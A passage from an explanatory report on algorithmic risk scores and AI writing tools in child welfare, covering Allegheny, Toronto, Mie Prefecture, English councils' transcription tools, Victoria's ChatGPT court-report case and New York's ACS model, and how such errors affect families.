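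Many participants who favoured equal error rates did not want to achieve them by making the model less accurate for one group. Others thought that a fair model could flag more children in one group if those children faced more danger. Some participants thought the questions were about whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair, while others thought they were about whether developers should force the model to produce equal rates.

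With only 12 participants, the percentages are weak evidence of public opinion. The participants' reasons are more useful, because they show that people can agree that a model should be equally accurate for everyone and still disagree about what to do when it is not. The participants also compared 14 pairs of invented cases and were unanimous on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other.

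### When better rankings meet scarce services

Even a model with unbiased data can produce large differences between groups if an agency can help only a few families. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that making such a model more accurate can worsen relative inequality. Suppose one group has a slightly higher average risk than another. An imprecise score ranks families from both groups near the top, partly by luck. Making the score precise removes that luck, so more of the limited help goes to the group with the higher average.

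In their model, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection is roughly proportional to e^(*t* × *ρ* × Δ), where *t* is the cut-off, which rises as places become scarcer, *ρ* measures how closely the score follows the underlying risk, and Δ is the difference in average risk. In an example with invented data and places for 5 percent of people, a perfect score would select 7.4 percent of one group and 2.6 percent of the other. Applying the same model to a score that is mostly noise (*ρ* = 0.2) gives about 5.5 and 4.5 percent.

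The researchers tested the idea on 583 families who worked with the Children's Aid Society of Toronto between 2022 and 2025. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes classified as recording no progress. Families served by teams in inner Toronto had slightly higher average scores than those served by outer teams (0.44 compared with 0.39).

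| Share of families selected for extra help | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.2 | 6.8 points |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 | 11.1 points |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 points |

The ratio rises as places become scarcer, but the gap in percentage points rises and then falls. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio, arguing that everyone's chances are small when help is scarce and that a family's chances relative to others show how open the service is to that family. An agency counting how many families lose out might reasonably prefer the gap.

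Allegheny's scores follow the same pattern. In the revised data, 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children had high-risk scores, a ratio of 1.4. Fewer children had scores high enough for a mandatory investigation, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. The ratio was higher, at 1.6, but the gap fell from about 18 to 12 percentage points. Whether a stricter cut-off looks more equal can therefore depend on whether we compare ratios or percentage-point gaps.

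The Toronto test does not show that a more accurate model would have harmed anyone. The researchers imitated less accurate models by adding random noise to the existing score, and they compared areas of the city, not racial groups. At the scarcest level of help, the percentages amount to about 16 inner and 13 outer families. If inner Toronto families were making less progress, giving them more of the help might be right. If selection instead led to an investigation that families did not want, the same ranking would disadvantage inner Toronto families.

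Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies test how unequal their selections would become if budgets shrank. An agency could also give every family above a certain score an equal chance in a lottery. That would spread places more evenly, but some families would lose out to others with lower scores. Funding more places would reduce the inequality without that trade-off.

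## What happens to families who are scored wrongly?

It is hard to say that any single risk score was wrong. In Allegheny's test data, about 45 percent of referrals with the highest score, 20, did not lead to a removal within two years, so a child who scored 20 and stayed safely at home may be in that group. A score is clearly wrong when the records behind it are missing or mistaken, as they were during the county's software fault in 2016 and 2017. In both cases, the family can face an investigation when no child is in danger, or a child in danger can go without a visit.

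### From one high score to the next

In Allegheny, the caseworker who visits the home after a high score never sees it. This protects a family flagged by mistake, because the caseworker does not start from the score when judging what is happening at home. But the caseworker may interview the child's doctor and teachers, so other people are likely to learn that the county is investigating.

Even if the investigator finds nothing, the referral stays on file for about 16 months, until the county has to delete it. If someone calls again during that time, the earlier referral is likely to raise the new score.

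The call has this effect even if the county doesn't investigate, because the county also records the referrals it closes. An investigation adds to the record if it leads the agency to open a case or place the child in foster care. Earlier foster care permanently remains a predictor, so a mistaken removal could raise a child's score for the rest of childhood.

A similar loop could affect the model itself. If high scores lead to more removals from certain kinds of family, a model trained on those removals will give similar families higher scores. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with Colorado's Office of Respondent Parents' Counsel, described this in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* as a system "processing its own process". Allegheny's developers built the second version of their tool with outcome data that ended in July 2016,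 the month before screeners began using the first, so the scores had not affected that data. Any model trained on later records would learn partly from decisions that the scores had influenced.

The feedback loop can also correct errors, because each investigation that ends without a removal tends to lower the scores that the next version of the tool gives similar families. Errors build up only if investigators also remove children who would have been safe at home. None of the evaluations of Allegheny's tool measured how often investigators do this.

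### The Hackney family

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who live near Pittsburgh, fear that they lost their daughter because of a score. In autumn 2021, when she was about seven months old, she began refusing her bottles. Baby formula was scarce, and ABA Journal reports that the parents crossed state lines to look for it and changed brands. They called their paediatrician, who eventually told them to take her to the emergency room. According to an Associated Press (AP) story republished by Youth Today, she arrived severely dehydrated and malnourished.

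Lauren and Andrew Hackney's daughter recovered in hospital, but the county took her into custody instead of letting her go home. Her parents believe that hospital staff reported them. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. AP reported in 2023 that they feared the scoring tool had discriminated against them.

Almost two years after the removal, the girl was still in care. In July 2023 a judge allowed the parents to keep seeing her twice a week, for four supervised and three unsupervised hours. The unsupervised time came in blocks of 30 to 45 minutes. The court then moved an October hearing to January 2024 to wait for a psychologist's evaluation.

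Nobody has published the family's score. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." This is hard to reconcile with the county's statement that caseworkers never see the score, although the caseworker could have heard about it from a colleague. It is unclear whether the score affected the case. The county must investigate every abuse report whatever the score, and the published accounts do not show how it classified this one. A report that a baby had arrived at hospital severely dehydrated would probably have led to an investigation even without the tool. Keeping her in care was then a court's decision.

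The Hackneys may have been harmed by a bad score, by a bad decision unrelated to the score, or by neither. Frank filed a disability discrimination complaint with the Justice Department on their behalf, and filed or helped with similar complaints for two other Allegheny families. The department was scrutinising the tool, according to an AP report published in Fortune (2023). Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's designers, told ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that left out parents' mental health and substance use. She added that the score was only one part of a wider review.

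### What an investigation or a removal does

Evaluations of scoring tools have measured the benefits of intervention better than its harms. The Allegheny hotline data suggest that investigations reduce later referrals on average, but that average includes families in real difficulty. An investigation can do little to make safe children safer, so their families mostly experience its harms, such as fear, shame and time off work. These harms do not appear in referral records, and most would not appear in hospital records either.

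The evidence on removal in these studies is also hard to interpret. In the Colorado trial, children who entered foster care had much worse scores on the index of hospital visits than those who did not. Removal may have harmed them, or the agency may have removed the children who were already in most danger. In Japan, Mie Prefecture's child guidance centre reported in a presentation on its AI system that, in about 6,000 records, taking a child into temporary custody reduced the rate of repeat abuse reports. But children taken into custody differ from those left at home. As with the Northampton County trial, time away from their parents could also itself reduce reports.

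Delay makes a mistaken removal harder to reverse. American federal law generally requires a state to start court proceedings to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the previous 22 months in foster care. A baby who enters care at seven months can reach that limit before her second birthday.

Fear of removal can also affect families who are not under investigation. Mie Prefecture's official review of a child's death (2024) describes a mother who gave birth alone at home and told nobody. She was afraid that the child guidance centre would be angry with her and take her older children into custody.

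### Risks that agencies add

*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) argues that the child welfare system itself creates risk for families. The researchers studied 12,391 case notes about 462 families, from staff at an agency in the American Midwest who help parents keep their children at home or get them back. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to sort the notes into 19 themes. They steered the model with words such as "drug", "rent" and "court" to separate problems within a family from outside pressures and the demands of the system, then read the notes that best matched each theme.

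One mother told her caseworker that her home might have a rodent infestation and that the landlord was slow to act. The caseworker pressed the landlord to deal with it, then carried out a home safety assessment, which permanently added the new risks to the mother's file. In another case, parents were missing supervised visits with their son while they looked for stable housing, which they believed the judge would require. The caseworker mainly wanted documents proving which services they had attended. A model trained on records like these could count both the infestation and the missed visits against the parents.

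The notes also show problems coming and going during a case. A parent might lose a job just as a grandmother began helping with the children, so a score calculated on one day would poorly reflect the family's situation in the following months. Saxena and colleagues looked at this pattern only among families with more than 40 recorded interactions with the agency, whose cases are likely to be more complicated than most.

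These examples show how an agency can make a family's position worse, but not how often it does. Investigators had already substantiated maltreatment in the cases referred to this agency, so its families' experiences are weak evidence of what happens after a false alarm. Caseworkers wrote all the notes, and parents might describe the same events differently.

False information can enter a child's file even when everyone is trying to help. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years studying a Wisconsin agency for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Caseworkers there had to complete a 104-item questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) for each foster child. Its designers intended it to help professionals share information and plan care, but an algorithm also used the answers to recommend mental health services,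 choose the level of foster home and set the payment to foster parents.

Foster parents were paid more for children with greater needs, so caseworkers exaggerated children's problems. Often the basic rate was too low, and they wanted to stop a good foster home from giving up a child. Some foster parents also pressed for the rate they had received for a previous child. If a child got better, the payment fell, which penalised the foster parents who had helped most. Some children were sent to therapy they did not need, and their records no longer described them accurately.

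Flagging too many children can also hurt those who need help. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research on a tool that refers foster children at risk of sex trafficking to a specialist team. The tool sent the team many more cases, but the team got no extra resources, and the children who most needed its expertise received too little attention.

Staff at the agency preferred a simpler tool they had developed themselves, which made no predictions. In regular meetings, they discussed and scored seven aspects of a child's life, such as relationships and the effects of trauma, and tracked how these changed. The tool required extensive training and time for the meetings, and it could not help if lawyers in court opposed a child's return because of a parent's past. The evidence that it improved cases comes mainly from the people who used it. Neither tool screens calls, so the study is better evidence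 of how incentives distort records than of how accurate a score like Allegheny's is.

### What affected families fear and want

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they distrusted the existing system. The researchers concluded that more transparency and better communication could make people more comfortable. Two of the five researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, designed the Allegheny tool.

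Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. In seven design workshops, 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it worried that the models would continue or worsen its problems. They suggested using data to support affected communities, and proposed alternatives that needed little or no technology.

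The two studies' recommendations differ partly because Brown and colleagues looked for ways to make people more comfortable with algorithms, while Stapleton and colleagues invited people to propose alternatives. Neither study used a random sample of families. But if parents object mainly because they distrust the agency, a more accurate score or a clearer leaflet will not be enough to win them over. They might be more willing to accept a tool that found them a nursery place than one that decided whether to investigate them.

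### When a child in danger gets a low score

When a low score misses a child at risk, there is less evidence of the error than when a family is flagged by mistake. If a screener closes a referral under Allegheny's low-risk protocol, no one records what a visit would have found. The removal model is trained only on investigated cases, so its training data omits the mistake too. The error may be discovered only if someone calls again or the child is badly hurt. In the meantime, a low score can make it easier for a busy worker to justify doing nothing.

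The official review of the death of a four-year-old girl in Tsu, Mie Prefecture, in May 2023 found that an AI result played almost no part in the prefecture's decision not to take her into temporary custody. The Japan Times (2023) had reported that the decision was "based on an artificial intelligence assessment", which made the case seem to be an example of harm from a wrong score.

The girl had spent her first two years in residential care. On 8 February 2022, after she had returned to her mother, her nursery reported bruises on both of her cheeks and ears, and the girl said her mother had hurt her. Staff from the child guidance centre spoke to the mother at the front door. They did not check the bed or the toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. On the risk assessment form, they ticked "no" for items they had not checked. They decided advising the mother would be enough.

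The next day, the centre's software produced a figure of 39 percent, according to Kishimoto and Kudo. This was the share of similar past cases in which staff had taken the child into custody, not the girl's chance of being harmed. It therefore reflected past practice, and staff may have left some children at home because the prefecture's two shelters had only 35 places between them. The software looked for cases with similar answers on the risk assessment form, so it may have matched the girl with milder cases because of the unchecked "no" answers.

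The review found no sign in the login records that the caseworker or a supervisor had looked at the result on the day of the decision. According to the review, results normally arrived a day later, although the supplier, AiCAN, said its system could display them immediately. The head of the centre later said the 39 percent figure had seemed about right to specialists. Because the figure matched the staff's mistaken view, it gave them no reason to reconsider. The figure remained unchanged for more than a year because the centre did not meet the family again.

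During that time, several warning signs appeared. The girl had barely gained weight in about a year at the nursery. She stopped attending in July 2022 and missed a routine health check. The nursery asked the centre to visit in August and again in December, but the centre only checked that her older sister was going to school. In January 2023 the mother stopped sending the nursery her weekly messages explaining the absence. On 17 May the centre realised that it had not seen the girl for about ten months. She died nine days later, and police arrested her mother the following month. In March 2024 a criminal court found that the abuse had been continuing.

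Mie Prefecture now requires staff to check on children in person and to reassess the risk when a family's circumstances change. For children at home who do not attend nursery or school, it now requires checks at least every month instead of every three months.

### The harm of leaving information unused

Supporters of predictive tools argue that ignoring information an agency already holds is also a choice, and can also harm a child. The Mie review gives this argument some support. The nursery had the girl's weight measurements, the local health centre knew about the missed check, and a family support centre had heard the mother say she could not feel the girl was her own child. No one put these facts together in time. A system that combined them automatically and recalculated the risk whenever something changed might have prompted a visit. The review called for better software, training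 and routine use of AI, and did not recommend abandoning it.

But the child guidance centre knew by December 2022 that the girl had been absent for months, that she had missed her health check and that her nursery was worried about her, and it still did not send anyone to see her. Another alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

After two babies died in 2012, and before it introduced its AI system, Mie prefecture told staff to put a child's safety before their relationship with the parents. Mie's child guidance centre explained that it could accept taking a child into custody and later finding this unnecessary, but not leaving a child to die because staff were unsure.

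A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a child is in danger, *B* the benefit of an investigation to a child who is, and *C* the harm it does to a family whose children are safe. An investigation does more good than harm on average if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit (*B*) is 19 times as large as the harm (*C*), the agency should investigate whenever the chance of danger (*p*) is above 5 percent, and about 19 in 20 families investigated at that threshold will be safe. The threshold rises to about 9.5 percent if needless investigations do twice as much harm as the agency assumed, or if investigations do half as much good. Risk models estimate *p*, or the chance of a recorded event used as a proxy for danger, but an agency also needs evidence about *B* and *C* to set the threshold.

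## What changes when AI writes or reads the case file?

A transcription tool such as Magic Notes helps to write the case file that managers, conference chairs and judges rely on, although it doesn't give a family a risk score. Other AI tools search and summarise existing files. Readers may not know which sentences came from software.

### From a conversation to a case file

Transcription tools turn recorded speech into text, then use a language model to draft a document from it, such as a case note or a list of agreed actions. Some tools format the document to fit an agency's existing systems, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. The software may transcribe a word incorrectly, or the model may add, omit or reword something even when the transcript is correct.

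Drafting an assessment also involves deciding which facts are strengths and which are concerns. Suppose a mother phones the social worker several times a week. An AI draft could describe this as willingness to ask for help or as evidence that she cannot cope. A tired social worker who would have chosen the first description may accept the second if it is already in the draft.

Other tools help staff read existing files. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for the Department for Education, lists better search and analysis of case records as an opportunity. A social worker taking over a case with six years of notes might ask for a summary. Even if every sentence were accurate, the summary would mislead her if it listed three reports of domestic violence but left out that the father moved away after the third. A search could also mislead her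 by finding an allegation but not the later note in which a doctor ruled it out.

Software can also pick out possible signs of risk from the notes, such as drinking or missed appointments. A supervisor might learn that one file contains eight references to alcohol and another only one. The first family will probably get more attention, even if all eight references concern the same evening.

### How many English councils use AI

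The best national figures come from the Local Government Association's survey *Data and digital maturity in children's social care*, published in July 2026. The association ran it with the Department for Education in November and December 2025, and 110 of the 151 authorities invited took part. Four-fifths of those 110 used AI in children's services. Of the 87 that answered a further question about their tools, 95 percent used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant built into standard office software, and 53 percent used Magic Notes. That means roughly 42 percent of all the authorities that took part used Magic Notes.

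The respondents were mostly heads of data and other senior staff, who may not know everything their social workers do with these tools. The high figure for Copilot could include a lot of informal use.

Only 4 percent of councils had an AI strategy specific to children's services, though 38 percent had a strategy for the whole council and 74 percent had guidance for staff. Practice across England may be weaker than these figures suggest, because inspectors had rated 32 percent of the councils that did not reply to the survey "requires improvement", compared with 15 percent of those that did. The Department for Education's non-statutory national advice, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), came a year after the survey.

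### Who measured the time saved

Social workers have good reason to want help with paperwork. In a survey by their professional association, cited by Research in Practice, 350 social workers reported working an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, claimed that AI could "almost halve" the time spent on paperwork, which on these figures would free about 14 hours a week.

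Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, reported that its own pilot of Magic Notes saved staff up to nine hours a week on administration, a smaller but still large saving. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, described the results in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He chose an adult protection team for the pilot partly because it had many vacancies, and the figure relies partly on what staff reported. He gave no comparison with a similar team working without the tool. The council has since trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use it regularly, and plans to repeat an earlier study of how children's social workers spend their time.

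Other evaluations involve the companies that sell the tools. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some suppliers promise to produce a pilot and evaluation jointly with every council that uses their product. Councils have no independent evidence on how the products compare for accuracy or bias.

Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of AI on society. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews covering 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used transcription tools. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. They also said they paid more attention to children and families when they did not have to take notes.

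The time saved depends on how carefully social workers check the draft. Some compared every line with their memory of the conversation and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes, then pasted the text into the council's system. An evaluation that measured only time would therefore make the least careful workers look the most successful. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar that council evaluations tend to focus on efficiency, although some better-resourced councils had looked at other effects.

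Managers also decide how to use the saved hours. Morgan said the Dumfries and Galloway project was not meant to save money. But Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 social care jobs that the council is cutting. If councils use the saved hours to cut jobs or increase caseloads, social workers will have less time to check what the software wrote.

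### Mistakes in the records

One social worker told the Ada Lovelace researchers that an AI draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names. In one example, the draft included irrelevant details such as the weather or a pet, when the important information was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments at home. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

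None of the interviewees thought such errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. Some people are probably overconfident about their own checking. The interviews cannot show how often errors reach official files, and nobody has measured this nationally.

A social worker who remembers the conversation can easily notice a fabricated suicide risk. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot. Each summary might look reasonable, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many of them. Recording can also change what people say. Some social workers reported that children were uncomfortable with the device because they had had bad experiences of recorded police interviews.

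Handwritten notes contain mistakes too, and Parker accepts that AI records might be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. A little evidence for this comes from South Korea, where four social workers in older adult care tried an AI scribe for two weeks. Joung, Nam and colleagues report in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that it brought up information the workers had missed during interviews. A proper test would take both kinds of record, after social workers had checked them, and compare them with recordings of the same visits.

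People's acceptance of the tools also seems to depend on whether a social worker checks the output. Researchers at the University of York gave English carers different versions of an imaginary care assessment. Carers gave much lower ratings when the scenario did not mention that a social worker had checked the AI summary. When it did, they rated the process as more transparent than one with handwritten notes, but worse for privacy. A parent who fears losing a child might react differently from a carer considering an assessment of someone's care needs.

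### The doll in a Victorian court report

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the information commissioner for the Australian state of Victoria, describes a case in which human checking failed. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders.

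The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it presented the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's manager approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's strange language and weak risk assessment. The department replaced the report, and the error did not change the decisions about the child.

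The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered personal information, including names. It could not confirm this because the department's logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what staff typed there.

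For the same reason, the scale of the problem is uncertain. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. An internal review of the worker's wider unit found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 cases over a year. The signs included unusual language, which does not prove that ChatGPT was used.

OVIC found serious breaches of the state's rules on accuracy and security. It ordered the department to block child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, until 5 November 2026. English councils were adopting Copilot widely during the same period. A secure version of such a tool can prevent leaks, but it can still produce a draft that describes evidence of abuse as good parenting.

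### Can a language model recognise progress?

A child welfare agency in Toronto worried that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* examined whether a language model could read the agency's case notes and track families' progress towards the goals in their service plans, such as attending treatment or learning to handle conflict.

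The researchers used records from 720 families and chose 100 cases for the main test, 25 from each of four groups by length. They gave the model a case note and one activity from the family's plan, and asked it to summarise the note, then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed that someone was working on the activity or had completed it. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

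The table compares the two sets of labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
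| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Suppose 60 of 100 notes from a case in the third group are relevant to the plan. At these rates, the model would correctly mark 51 of them as relevant, but it would also mark 19 of the other 40. More than a quarter of the notes it marked would be irrelevant, and a manager who relied on the results might think a stalled case was moving forward.

Some errors came from ordinary phrases with a special meaning in social work. When a plan called for a "safety plan", the model marked notes about safety in general. It also missed a note about a mother who was staying voluntarily in hospital, because it did not connect the hospital's acronym with her goal of using mental health services. As a result, a parent could lose credit for seeking help.

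The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, because it could run on local computers without sending private records elsewhere. They had also removed names, which made it hard to tell which parent a note was about. A newer, larger model given the original notes would probably do better. The Toronto risk scores used in *The Accuracy Trap* relied on a similar classification of notes, so this kind of error can also affect a score.

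Better technology would not settle every disagreement, because the professionals themselves were sometimes unsure. In one family, the plan was for the parents to work with a mediator, but they fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating. The agency's staff saw arguments for and against counting this as work on the plan. In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's arrest often made the plan out of date. The researchers see more promise in using models to point staff to such changes than in using models to judge whether a family has made progress.

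### One false sentence on its way to court

In this invented example, a mother in England tells a social worker during a home visit, "I wouldn't leave her with my brother when he's been drinking." The transcription software turns "wouldn't" into "would". The social worker has four more visits that day and does not notice.

| Document | Wording | How the mother could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
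| Transcript | "I would leave her with my brother when he's been drinking." | Read the transcript soon after the visit |
| Assessment | Mother leaves her daughter with a relative who drinks. | Comment on the draft before a manager approves it |
| Conference report | There is a pattern of unsafe childcare. | Ask which events the pattern refers to |
| Court statement | Mother has admitted leaving her daughter with a drunk adult. | Ask her lawyer to check the original recording |

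The claim becomes more serious at each stage because each document builds on the previous one. By the time the case reaches court, the bundle (the file for the judge) contains several documents that seem to confirm one another but all depend on one wrong word. An AI summary of the file could become another such document.

The easiest time to correct the mistake is just after the visit, when both women remember the conversation. But only 5 percent of the councils in the July 2026 survey had technology that let parents or carers view a child's records, and 14 percent had technology for contributing to them. Other councils could still send the mother a copy of the note.

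At a child protection conference, a parent may see only the phrase "a pattern of unsafe childcare". If she just denies it, the professionals may think she does not understand the risk. She has a better chance of challenging it if she asks for the evidence and learns it is a single sentence from one visit.

In care proceedings, the parents' lawyers receive the council's evidence and can question the social worker. If a parent disputes an AI-written note of a conversation, the lawyers could quickly settle the dispute with the recording, provided the council kept it. Otherwise, the court has to weigh the parent's memory against a note that the social worker approved at the time. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that transcription is already affecting the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice.

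A social worker could make the same mistake in handwritten notes, with no recording to check them against. Transcription could therefore make errors easier to prove, if councils tell parents they used it and keep the audio long enough. But the council would then hold recordings of some of a family's most private conversations. The mother can also ask the council to correct its records under data protection law.

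These safeguards work less well when an error favours the parent. If the mother had said "I would" and the transcript read "I wouldn't", she would have little reason to point it out. Her daughter's safety would then depend on someone else noticing the error, as it did in Victoria.

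## Why can a family rarely learn why it was flagged?

When a risk model flags a family, the parents usually have no written explanation that they could check for errors, as they could with a social worker's notes. The agency may not tell them that it uses a model, or may not disclose the score. The records behind the score may contain other people's confidential information, and a supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works. Even if all of this were disclosed, the parents would probably receive a list of statistical factors rather than an ordinary reason such as "the teacher saw a bruise".

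New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), built its own model and publishes a description of it every year, but families cannot find out whether the model flagged them.

### What New York's model predicts

ACS has used its Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol tool since May 2018. The tool scores every child in an open investigation on about the tenth day, whereas Allegheny's tool helps decide which referrals to investigate. The score is the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, according to the agency's entry in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Each case takes the score of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit then reviews the highest-scoring cases, about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each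 year.

The unit can review only about 6 percent of cases, so whether it reviews a family can depend on how other families score. The same score might lead to a review in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) made more about the model public, drawing on an internal audit that reporters obtained through a public records request. The model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls to the agency about a child. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* also lists whether a parent was abused as a child. According to the audit, severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about the flagged cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct",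 but the model still did better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old.

Parts of The Markup's account may now be out of date, because it described a model based on cases from 2013 and 2014, and ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The agency says it now uses only its own administrative data, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. It does not list the variables, so a parent cannot tell whether her neighbourhood still counts, or whether "time in foster care" includes time she spent in care as a child.

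ACS disclosed six algorithmic tools in the March 2026 report, two of them first used in 2025. One of the new tools scores children about 100 days after their family starts receiving preventive services, which aim to keep families together. Managers use the scores to decide which families' planning meetings an ACS specialist should attend. ACS says it wants families to take part in these meetings with "clear, evidence-based information", but its entry does not mention showing them the score.

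### Who knows about a flag

If the model flags a case, a senior specialist may meet the investigators and direct them to do more. According to The Markup, this can mean interviewing relatives and others who know the family, referring the family to services, or consulting the agency's family court lawyers. ACS's public entry describes the review more modestly, as a check for gaps in required documentation or practice. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect cases, including whether they lead to more removals, so even the agency could not tell a parent what difference a flag usually makes.

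ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. It withholds the scores even from the reviewers, although they presumably know that their cases ranked highly. A caseworker could therefore conduct an extra interview because of the model and honestly tell the parents that she has never seen a score.

As in Allegheny, keeping scores from caseworkers helps them judge a home on what they see there, but it also means the score leaves little trace in the records a family's lawyer receives. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing her organisation receives from ACS in these cases suggests the agency used such a tool.

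Karlena Hamblin, a parent The Markup interviewed, grew up in foster care. She lost her son to foster care in 2017 after checking herself into a psychiatric ward while her sister looked after him. At the time of the interview, ACS was investigating the care of her baby daughter. The agency scores every child in an active investigation, so she can assume it scored her daughter, but she cannot find out whether the score led to a review.

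ACS has named the tool in the city's public reports, so EFF, a digital rights group, exaggerates when it says that the algorithm operates "in complete secrecy". But those reports describe tools, not individual cases, and several lawyers and parents first heard of the model from The Markup. The reports also depend on agencies to disclose their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit that covered this arrangement. In December 2025, New York State enacted a law on government agencies' automated decision-making. The summary in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025) mentions impact assessments and disclosure of the tools, but not telling individuals about their scores.

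Robin Frank, the Hackneys' lawyer in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that many people do not know Allegheny's tool is in use. Staff may not know about such tools either. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 17 of 20 child welfare workers were unaware of the algorithms their agency used.

In New York, predictive models have not given families a clearer view of the decisions in their cases. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technology*, from the US Administration for Children and Families, argues that such models can produce "greater visibility and accountability for decisions". That may be true for managers, who can see how thousands of cases rank.

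### Confidential records and trade secrets

A full explanation could expose other people's private information, because a family's score may draw on records about everyone in the household. A mother might learn that her partner has had addiction treatment, or a violent father might learn what his daughter said to a counsellor. The explanation could also reveal who called the agency. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes a mother whose trusted therapist reported her. If her explanation had included "report from a mental health professional", she would have known who made the call.

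Supporters of predictive models, such as FREOPP (2026), say that the models should follow the confidentiality rules that already cover child welfare records. Those rules protect families from outsiders but do not settle what one member of a household may learn about another. An agency could tell a mother only that there were "three referrals in two years", without giving dates or naming callers. That would protect the callers, but she could not tell whether one of the referrals was really about another family.

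Trade secrecy is a different problem because it protects a company, not a person. It does not apply to New York's model, which has no outside supplier. ACS still refused a public records request for its algorithm, citing an exemption for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

Many English councils would have to buy a model, and the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) warns that suppliers may withhold information for commercial reasons. A companion volume from the department says that this should never stop a council from explaining a tool to the people it affects, and advises councils to secure a contractual right to publish information. Publishing the code would help outside experts more than parents, who would also need their own family's data to work out why they received their score.

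### Explaining an invented score

Suppose an agency does agree to explain a score. The usual method is a feature-based explanation, which divides the score among the predictors. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes a popular version called Shapley explanations, which use a simpler model to approximate the original one for a single case. The contributions add up to the difference between this person's result and a baseline:

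total for this family = baseline total + sum of the contributions

If the original model is a weighted sum, and the method treats the predictors as independent, the calculation is simple:

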